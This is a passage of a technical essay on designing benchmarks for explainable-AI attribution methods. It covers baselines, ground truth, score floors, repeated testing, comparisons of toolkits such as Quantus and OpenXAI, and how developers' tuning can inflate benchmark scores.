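A benchmark designer should first write down the question an attribution has to answer. For a lender, it might be "How much did each feature raise this applicant's predicted risk above that of someone who barely qualified?" The answer is a set of contributions measured from a specified baseline, so the designer would not mark SHAP down for failing to return slopes. The designer could still include a method that returns slopes by multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its baseline value and labelling the result as converted. A lender who wants slopes needs a separate ranking.

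For the reasons given earlier, the correct answer should come from the model, and the designer should check that the model learned what the benchmark assumes. High accuracy on test data does not always show this. Suppose a network is trained to follow the formula 2x on data between 1 and 3. It matches the formula there but returns 2 for every input below 1. At x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the feature's contribution is 4 − 0 = 4 under the formula but 4 − 2 = 2 in the network. SHAP would correctly return 2, and a benchmark that took its answer from the formula would count this as an error. The designer should therefore compare the network with the formula at the baseline too, and at the mixtures of input and baseline that the methods use.

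A designer who plants a feature, such as a watermark, can check that removing it reduces the model's accuracy to chance and that adding it changes the prediction. If either check fails, an attribution that ignores the feature may be correct.

As earlier sections showed, tests tend to favour methods that alter the input in the same way the test does, but this is sometimes fair. If a user wants to know what would happen if one word were missing, deleting the word is the right test, and occlusion should rank first. The designer should therefore choose alterations that fit the user's question. If several fit, the designer should run each and report the results separately.

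### Publish the settings and set a floor

The designer should fix and publish each method's baseline, number of samples and image segments, and whether the test uses signed scores or absolute values. Any of these can change a ranking. If developers may tune their settings, they should do so on data not used for the final ranking. Reporting how many times each method runs the model also helps, since KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples may beat KernelSHAP with 50 only because it runs the model more times.

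*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting tests, with fields for the property a test is meant to measure, its assumptions, its known failures and how a method could score well without being better. The form would prevent many misunderstandings, but it has no field for whether a high or a low score is good. This omission matters because even the paper's own example describes a high area under the curve as a good result on the deletion test, when a low area is better.

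A method's benchmark score is hard to interpret without a floor, set by random attributions, and a ceiling, set by a known correct attribution. If a method scores 0.70 when random attributions score 0.60 and the correct attribution scores 0.75, it has achieved two thirds of the possible improvement. Lee and colleagues point out that most tests without a ground truth give only a rough idea of how methods compare. For images, the designer should include an edge detector as another baseline, because a method can beat random attributions by outlining objects.

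### Repeat the test and keep the results apart

Testing thousands of images on one network gives a precise result about that network. To find out whether the result holds more widely, the designer has to train several networks from different random starting points, then vary the type of network and the dataset. For this purpose, the number of networks matters more than the number of images. If two methods are equally good, one would beat the other on at least five of six networks about 22% of the time by luck, and on all six about 3% of the time.

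A single average over all these conditions can hide which method is better for a user's own case. If DeepSHAP beats another method on 70% of ImageNet images and 30% of MNIST images, pooling equal numbers of images from each gives 50%, which wrongly suggests that the choice of method does not matter.

The leaderboard by Duan and colleagues has a similar problem. It combines all 26 conditions into one score per method, and gradient × input comes first with 2.32, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 2.07. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that one method beats the other, so a gap of 0.25 means gradient × input would win in about 56% of conditions, which is close to a tie. A user with a particular network would do better to look up the result for the most similar condition.

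Publishing the code, trained models and attributions lets other people find mistakes and reinterpret results that are correct but easy to misread, such as the perfect scores of Integrated Gradients in OpenXAI.

### What the toolkits provide

No toolkit in the table covers all of these steps. Quantus (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) is a software library that researchers can apply to their own models. The other three also supply models and data. Meta-Rank is the benchmark by Duan and colleagues.

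| Toolkit | What it supplies | Source of the correct attribution | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 27 tests in six categories | supplied by the user, where a test needs one | a fixed set of models, data and settings |
| OpenXAI | eight datasets, trained models, 11 measures, random scores | coefficients of a logistic regression | a ranking for contributions; a ground truth for neural networks |
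| XAI-Units | tests of single behaviours, such as interactions | mostly the design of hand-built networks | evidence about large models trained on real data |
| Meta-Rank | 26 conditions with deletion tests | none | random scores; a ranking for each kind of use |

For a new project, it is reasonable to use XAI-Units to rule out software faults and unsuitable methods, then run a few suitable tests from Quantus on the project's own model. OpenXAI is a good starting point for tabular data if the user wants slopes. Leaderboards such as OpenXAI's and Meta-Rank's should give the date and software version of each entry, because a library fix can completely change a method's results, as it did for DeepLIFT in XAI-Units.

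Gevaert and colleagues propose a similar procedure for choosing a method. The user picks a simple baseline such as random scores, selects tests in a small pilot study, and discards methods that fail the parameter-randomisation check. The remaining methods must beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin before the user compares them in pairs. The procedure is practical, but unless the user chooses the tests by hand, it selects them by their consistency and their correlation with one another. A user who needs contributions should therefore first remove any test that rewards slopes, even a consistent one.

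### Why there is no standard test

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted more than 360 measures of explanation quality into 41 groups. (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues put the number of measures in the review at over 400.) The measures cover seven goals, including faithfulness, stability, plausibility and brevity, so many of them were not designed to agree with each other.

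The review also describes habits that have slowed agreement. Researchers use terms such as "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently, and many still support a new method with a few good-looking examples. Most earlier reviews covered only one type of explanation, one application area or a few well-known measures. An earlier version of the review, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), also notes that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

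Gipiškis and Kurasova found related problems in eleven surveys of the field. Different papers give the same name to different measures, or different names to the same property. Some measures are published only as formulas, without code. Researchers could fix these problems without agreeing on what an explanation should do.

A single standard test for all uses is probably the wrong goal, since users need different things from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is useful when the measures are different ways to assess the same property. If they assess different properties, their average is not a meaningful score for any of them, and the user should instead choose the measure that fits the task.

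### Methods tuned to the test

A public benchmark gives developers a reason to improve their score, even if the attributions get no better. Gipiškis and Kurasova describe how this could happen with the deletion metric. A method could assign high attributions to pixels whose removal makes the image especially unlike the network's training images. The output would then fall quickly when those pixels were deleted, even though the network had not relied on them. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best may arrive at such a method by accident.

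Trial and error can also produce an apparent improvement by luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a method that are all equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.9 standard errors above the true value. If the developer publishes only the version with that score, it will look like a real improvement.

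Some researchers openly optimise for the tests. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, which combines ten measures of faithfulness to train a system that produces explanations. This is fine if the measures capture what the user wants to know. But because the system was trained on those measures, good scores on them are weak evidence that its explanations are faithful in any other sense.

These works show that tuning is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens or how much it has distorted published rankings. Designers can still make tuning harder. They could publish the code and a set of practice models, but keep the models for the final ranking secret until developers have submitted their methods. If the benchmark uses planted features, they could also change the feature and its position each time. A method that had only learned to find watermarks in the top corner would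 then fail, while one that follows what the model uses would not. Tomsett and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new test also look for ways to trick it.
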